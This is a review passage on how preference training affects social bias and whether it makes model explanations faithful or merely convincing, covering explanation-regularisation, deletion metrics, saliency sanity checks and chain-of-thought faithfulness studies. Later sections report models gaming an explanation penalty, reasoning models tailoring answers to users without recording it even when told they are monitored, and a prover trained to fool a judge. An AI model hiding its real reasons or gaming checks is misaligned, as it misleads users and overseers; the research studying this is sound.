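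Preference training can reduce or increase social bias, and the clearest demonstration comes from video. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model that generates short videos, using different reward models. Developers had trained the existing reward models on people's choices between images. The prompts described 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading, and named a person's ethnicity but not their gender. AI models then labelled the gender of the person shown, and their labels closely matched human checks. The figures below are converted from the paper's measure of gender balance.

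| Reward model used in training | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| Built to favour men | 98% |
| Built to favour women | 65% |

Raters favoured pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities in the data behind HPSv2.0, and pictures of women for 11 of 18 in the data behind PickScore. These majorities are small and could be partly due to chance, but in each case the videos shifted towards the gender that raters had favoured. The data behind HPSv2.1 isn't public.

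The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Cai and colleagues trained both reward models on pairs of pictures showing the same activity and ethnicity, and reversed only which gender was preferred. The difference between 98% and 65% must therefore come from the preferences rather than a side effect of further training. However, a program assigned the labels, so the result shows that preferences can affect bias but doesn't establish what raters usually prefer.

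Correcting gender bias didn't correct ethnic bias. When the prompt didn't mention ethnicity, the original model showed mostly white people, and the chance that two videos showed people of different ethnic groups was about 14%. After training with the three existing reward models, that chance was between 10% and 15%. Preferences that favoured women did little for ethnic variety because they hardly rewarded the model for changing it.

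Preference training can also make a model better at avoiding bias on request. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models of different sizes, with and without an instruction to avoid stereotypes or discrimination. Models with at least about 22 billion parameters could follow such instructions, and larger models and those with more RLHF generally followed them better. Li and colleagues tested only models below that size, so their results may not apply to larger ones.

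The gain seems to come from the model following instructions rather than from raters having removed the bias, since the user or developer still has to ask the model to avoid bias. The largest models could also overcorrect. In a simulated law school course admission, some instructions led them to favour Black students over white students with the same profile. The tests named the group or showed gender through pronouns, so they measured overt bias. An instruction to ignore race may do less when the only sign of race is how a person writes, because the model would first have to treat its reaction to the dialect as a reaction to race.

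## Does human feedback make a model's explanations faithful or only convincing?

Human feedback can make a model's explanation more plausible without making it more faithful to what produced the output. For example, a defendant's dialect can influence a model's verdict even when the model gives a respectable reason for it, and a rater who approves of that reason doesn't find out whether it was the real one. This problem is easiest to study in classifiers, because researchers can mark, delete or replace parts of the input and see what happens.

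### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a loss that discourages a model from using inputs a person has marked as irrelevant. For one training example it is

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

Here A_d is 1 if the person marked input d (a pixel, for instance) as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. The derivative measures how much a small change in the input would change the log-probabilities. The last term is ordinary regularisation. If the person marks every input, the middle term also becomes a general regulariser. The loss reduces the influence of irrelevant inputs but doesn't try to increase the influence of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large that influence should be.

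The cow classifier shows how this works. Let its score be z = a × cow + b × grass, and let p = σ(z) be the probability of "cow". The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p, so the sum changes with grass at the rate b(1 − 2p). If a person marks grass as irrelevant, the penalty is

λ₁ × b² × (1 − 2p)²

When the classifier is confident, with p = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.96 × λ₁b². Training therefore pushes b towards zero without constraining a. A penalty on the slope of p would be much weaker, because that slope is b × p(1 − p), about 0.01b. This may be why Ross and colleagues got the best results with log-probabilities.

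Their clearest test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for ordinary digits. This is good evidence that the network had stopped relying on the squares, because the test measured its answers and not its explanations. However, the marks were perfect because the researchers had added the squares themselves.

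Ross and colleagues also got this result without any marks. They trained one network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first was most sensitive to. On the digits, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later networks began using the squares again. A person would still have to choose among the networks, but that is much less work than marking thousands of images.

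*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the loss to a real problem, detecting a leaf disease in sugar beet. The images showed leaf discs on a nutrient gel. A network using hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, reached 99% accuracy (averaged over the healthy and diseased classes), but its saliency maps showed that it identified diseased samples by the gel. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network.

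The new maps highlighted the leaf, and often the disease spots on it. The researchers then replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average to check whether the network had really stopped using the gel.

| Test images | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

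A score of 50% is no better than guessing, so the guided network depended less on the background. Its score still fell by 8 to 13 points when the background changed. Either it still used the gel a little, or it did worse because the images were artificial. With ordinary colour photographs, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

### What people judge when they rate an explanation

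Most studies test a model's explanation by asking people to judge it or by comparing it with one that a person gave. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that label film reviews as positive or negative. Both give each sentence a weight and classify the review from the weighted sum. One learned the weights from the labels alone, and the other also learned from sentences that people had marked as rationales.

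Online workers compared two copies of each review, each highlighting the three sentences that one of the networks weighted most heavily, and chose the set that better supported the label. They preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences for 72 of 166 reviews and the other network's for 34, and found them equally good for 60. In the paper's examples, the network trained without rationales tended to pick sentences about the plot, while the rationale-trained network picked the reviewer's opinions.

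The workers couldn't know which sentences had determined the label, so their ratings measure plausibility. The highlighted sentences still deserve some trust, because the network uses their weights in its calculation. But an average review has 32 sentences. If the three highlighted ones have a weight of 0.9 each and the rest 0.3 each, the highlighted sentences make up only 24% of the total weight.

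Both networks had classified all 166 reviews correctly. On reviews that both got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one, but there were too few cases to be sure. If the pattern is real, the rationale-trained network's explanations would be less likely to help a user notice an error, even if they reflected its mistaken decision more faithfully.

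People's trust also depends on explanations they can't check. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated AI that learned to classify tiny black-and-white images by a simple rule, with its accuracy rising from 50% to 100%. Some participants also saw dots, placed by the researchers, on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. When the dots ended up on the wrong pixels, people trusted the AI less, even though its predictions had become perfect. A developer could presumably raise trust by moving the dots to the right pixels without changing the model.

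Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured how accuracy changes when classifiers are trained to give more plausible explanations. They combined the usual loss on full texts with a second loss, which rewards a classifier for responding more strongly to a human rationale than to random words from the same text. They generated explanations with LIME, a program that deletes words at random and records how the output changes. They scored plausibility from 0 to 100 by how much LIME's explanation overlapped with the human rationale. They varied the weight of the second loss to produce a range of classifiers, then picked a good compromise between accuracy and plausibility for each model and dataset.

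| Dataset | Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in plausibility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Mini | −0.8 | +2.5 |
| Hate speech | Word frequencies | −9.4 | +7.0 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Film reviews | Word frequencies | +0.6 | +0.9 |

Only the word-frequency model on hate speech had a large loss, and it also had the largest gain. Elsewhere, both losses and gains were small. The researchers chose the trade-offs by eye from the test results, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

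### When the explanation is the training target

CYBORG makes saliency maps more stable, but stable maps aren't necessarily faithful. When training penalises differences between a model's explanation and a person's, the model can reduce the penalty by changing what it relies on or by changing only the explanation.

An invented network shows how feedback can make an explanation convincing without making it faithful. Let g be the amount of grass in a photograph, from 0 to 1. The network has an internal unit h = σ(20 × (g − 0.5)), which switches on sharply around g = 0.5, and its score for "cow" is 6h − 3. It gives a probability of 95% when g = 1 and 5% when g = 0, so its answer depends entirely on grass. Yet the slope of the score at either end is only about 0.005, compared with 6 for a network whose score is 6g − 3 and whose answers there are practically the same. Ross and colleagues' penalty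 squares the slope, so it is about a million times smaller for the first network.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that saliency is too unreliable a training signal for this purpose. They train models to give robust explanations and to rely less on the marked features, and report 20% fewer errors on test data than the best earlier methods. Robustness should make flat spots harder to exploit, at least where a small change is enough to move the input out of them.

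Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that text classifiers learn to satisfy the penalty without changing what they rely on. They trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive and penalised it when the attention in its top layer (the weight that layer gives each word) didn't match human rationales. They then computed explanations using methods the training had not targeted. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing rationale words from the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

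| How the explanation was computed | No guidance | Guided by top-layer attention | Guided by rollout, with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0.356 | 0.786 | 0.632 |
| Attention rollout (all layers) | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.891 |
| Input × gradient | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.676 |
| ALTI | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.879 |
| DecompX | 0.575 | 0.578 | 0.813 |

Guidance more than doubled the score of the targeted explanation but barely changed most of the others. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model was "hacking" the loss by leaving its less human-like computations in lower layers that the penalty didn't cover.

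The same guidance slightly improved classification on reviews from other sources. On one set of film reviews, the F1 score (combining precision and recall) rose from 91.0 to 93.1. The model's reliance on the marked words had hardly changed, so that can't explain the gain. Guidance mainly prevented the occasional training run that generalised badly, which sounds more like regularisation than learning from the rationales.

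The last column shows the results of guiding attention rollout, which traces attention through every layer, and requiring it to match the rationales almost as closely as the model could manage. Every kind of explanation moved clearly towards the human one, but classification got worse. F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on familiar reviews and also fell on all four unfamiliar datasets. The experiment covers one task and one base model, and a program derived the training rationales from people's ratings of individual phrases. With better rationales, accuracy might fall less.

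Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar split in images. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut (a coloured square, a type of background or a colour tint) that usually went with the right label. A computer supplied an exact outline of each item, so poor marks can't explain the split. The researchers then tested the networks on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

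Penalising explanations that strayed outside the outline, or rewarding ones that matched it, improved the match by up to 14 percentage points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on images with everything but the clothing hidden raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, and made the network depend more on the clothing in tests that showed only the item or only the shortcut. This worked better for the squares and backgrounds than for the tints, because a tint also covers the clothing. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the shifted images, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

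Ying and colleagues found with VisFIS that models tend to be more accurate when their explanations are both plausible and faithful. On this view, an explanation that matches the outline more closely should improve accuracy only if it also reflects what the network uses.

Some researchers, including Jacovi and Goldberg, object to training for plausibility at all, because it may produce explanations designed to persuade. Resck and colleagues reply that their method never trains the explanation. It changes how the classifier responds to the text, and LIME then describes the changed classifier. This removes the incentive to manipulate the explanation, but the explanation still needs testing because LIME only approximates the classifier.

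### Deleting words and scrambling weights

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing explanations of text classifiers, measures faithfulness by deleting words and comparing the probabilities of the model's prediction:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a review is negative. Without the highlighted words it is 55% sure, and with only those words it is 90% sure. Comprehensiveness is then 0.40 and sufficiency 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the prediction depends mostly on the highlighted words.

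By these measures, Resck and colleagues' method had mixed effects. On hate speech, sufficiency improved by 0.25 for DistilBERT and 0.40 for BERT-Mini, while comprehensiveness got worse by 0.03 and 0.05. The sufficiency gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem, because the second loss trains the classifier on rationales taken out of their texts, and it may simply have become used to fragments. Compared with their method, an earlier classifier whose attention was trained directly had better comprehensiveness (0.53 against 0.40) and almost the same sufficiency, so training an explanation directly doesn't always make it less faithful.

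Progress on these tests doesn't require human input. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) introduced the method that hides a model's least important features and trains it to give the same answer. The method produced visibly cleaner saliency maps on images. The table shows its effect on gradient-based explanations for text.

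| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 |

Sufficiency is again close to what the training rewards, since the model is trained to answer with the less important words hidden. The gain in comprehensiveness is better evidence. On artificial time series, the method made several kinds of explanation less accurate for transformers, a common type of network. It also tripled the time for each pass through one image dataset. But if a program can improve explanations this much, a study that credits human rationales with the same improvement needs a comparison with such a program. Neither Strout and colleagues' study nor Resck and colleagues' has one.

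The results of deletion tests also depend on how researchers remove the information. Ismail and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, where black pixels are known to carry no information. Replacing the important pixels with black, replacing them with the average shade, and retraining the model after the replacement gave three different estimates of how much those pixels mattered.

Kamp and colleagues examined what sufficiency measures when people choose the highlighted words. On average, the surrounding words made BERT more confident in the correct label but made ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, less confident. The score therefore depends on the model as much as on the highlighted words. They propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact".

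They also expected texts with low scores, where the rationale is enough by itself, to be the easiest to classify, but the opposite was true. On the task where rationales had helped BERT most, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. Part of this gap comes from how the score is defined, as the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given the rationale. If the model is right about the full text, the first probability is large, which tends to make the score high whatever the rationale contains.

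Deletion scores can also rise without the explanations improving. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) uses a program that detects when an input is missing words and changes the output only then. On one medical dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Training a model to do well on these tests could therefore produce high scores and meaningless explanations.

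Randomising the model tests a saliency map without deleting anything. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised models' weights, as Coglianese and Crum note, and also retrained models on shuffled labels. A faithful map should change in both tests.

Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Such a map can look convincing because it highlights the outline of a bird, which is where a person would look for one. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. That is reassuring for the methods above, since Ross and colleagues penalised gradients and Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM.

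Passing the randomization test is necessary but doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps of pure noise score well, because the noise also changes when the weights are randomized. The test also wouldn't detect the hacking that Ferreira and colleagues found, because attention trained to match human rationales depends on the trained weights and would change if they did.

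The most direct test is to build inputs on which the right and wrong reasons lead to different answers, as with the randomised grey squares. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses this test to check whether its models learned the suggested reasons, on the grounds that many saliency maps are poor guides to a model's behaviour.

### Explanations that language models write

A chatbot's explanation is text, so preference training can reward it directly. Suppose a model chose an answer because the user had hinted at it. It can give an honest explanation that mentions the hint, or one that cites evidence instead. If it starts out giving each half the time and raters prefer the one citing evidence in 60% of comparisons, RLHF with β = 0.1 raises that explanation's share to 98%. This can happen without any change in the answer or the model's reason for choosing it.

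Experiments have found that people can approve of explanations that aren't faithful. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps people predict its answers to related questions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was misleading about how the model answers such questions. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people about the models' other answers, and more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval may not be enough to fix this.

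In another common test, researchers add a cue to the question, such as a suggested answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used cues about the user's views, so their test is partly a test of sycophancy. They wrote 5,000 prompts. In one example, the user wants advice on a vote about resettling refugees, and the model can see signs of the user's politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as the results of a search of the user's email. It either summarized the user's views plainly or gave raw material from which the model had to infer them.

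An AI judge then read the reasoning and the answer separately. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those whose reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer, then

unrecorded tailoring = F × (1 − V)

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision, 30% of all answers follow the cue without recording it.

All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. It changed the gap in unrecorded tailoring between tool cues and user-message cues by at most 7 points.

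These figures probably include some coincidences. Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. Each issue had only two sides, so a model that ignored the cue would sometimes agree with the user anyway and have no influence to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue. Coincidence also doesn't readily explain why moving the same words from a message to a tool result made such a difference.

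Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's explanation omits a hint the model was given. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. The explanation may leave out what prompted it and still contain the steps that led to the answer, just as a student who has glimpsed the answer to a sum may still work it out properly. The omission makes the explanation incomplete, but finding out whether the model used the stated steps takes a further experiment, such as altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

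Rewarding correct answers doesn't make a model mention its shortcuts. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it follow wrong hints more and more often, but it seldom mentioned them in its reasoning. Four changes to the training made it mention them substantially more often.

The arithmetic experiment used no human preferences, and Gema and colleagues tested only finished models, so neither study can show how preference training affects whether a model mentions cues. The closest before-and-after comparison is Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, but it measured how persuasive the model's arguments were, not whether they gave its real reasons.

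Feedback can also reward explanations that people can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on school mathematics problems against a smaller model that judged whether its solutions were correct. They rewarded a helpful version of the larger model for correct solutions that the judge accepted, and a deceptive version for wrong solutions that fooled it. The judge became harder to fool because it kept training on both kinds of solution. People under time pressure also became better at checking the helpful version's solutions, but worse at catching the deceptive version's errors. Training only for correct answers, by contrast, can make solutions harder to follow.

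A solution that a person can check may not describe how the model found the answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid proof justifies its conclusion however the model arrived at it. It matters for decisions about loans or job applicants, because a model could list sound reasons for refusing an applicant when it actually refused because of the applicant's dialect.

### Which feedback should make explanations faithful?

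A rater who sees only one answer and its explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful. An explanation implies how the model would behave if the input were different, so feedback that rewards faithfulness has to depend on how the model behaves on such inputs.

Chen and colleagues' test could supply such feedback. Suppose a model has followed a professor's suggestion, and in 80% of such cases it would have answered differently without it. If the model's explanation mentions the professor, a reader will predict a different answer when the suggestion is removed and will be right 80% of the time. If the explanation cites only evidence, the reader will predict the same answer and be right 20% of the time. Rewarding the model when readers predict correctly therefore favours the honest explanation. The model could also score well by no longer following the professor, which would make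 the explanation that cites only evidence true.

Marking irrelevant inputs should work when a person knows for certain that they are irrelevant, as the biologist did with the gel, and when training changes what the model can gain from using them. Hiding the background does this more reliably than penalising a map. Schramowski and colleagues point out that their method assumes accurate feedback and explanations that are already faithful, and that even scientists don't always know the reasons behind a correct prediction.

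Marking the reasons a person would have used is riskier, because a model may have found other evidence that is just as good. Ferreira and colleagues' model lost accuracy when they forced a close match, which suggests that it had found such evidence. In that case, training penalizes an explanation for accurately reporting an unfamiliar reason. If the explanation can change independently of the decision, as top-layer attention and written text can, the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to give the expected reasons.

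Raters' dislike of an honest reason has the same effect. Few people would reward a chatbot for writing that it took a position because the user's emails sounded conservative. A developer who wants a model to disclose such influences would have to reward the admission separately from the behaviour, and would have to plant a cue to know that the influence was there. The developer would also have to keep some kinds of cue out of training, because a model could otherwise learn to mention only the cues that its developers plant.
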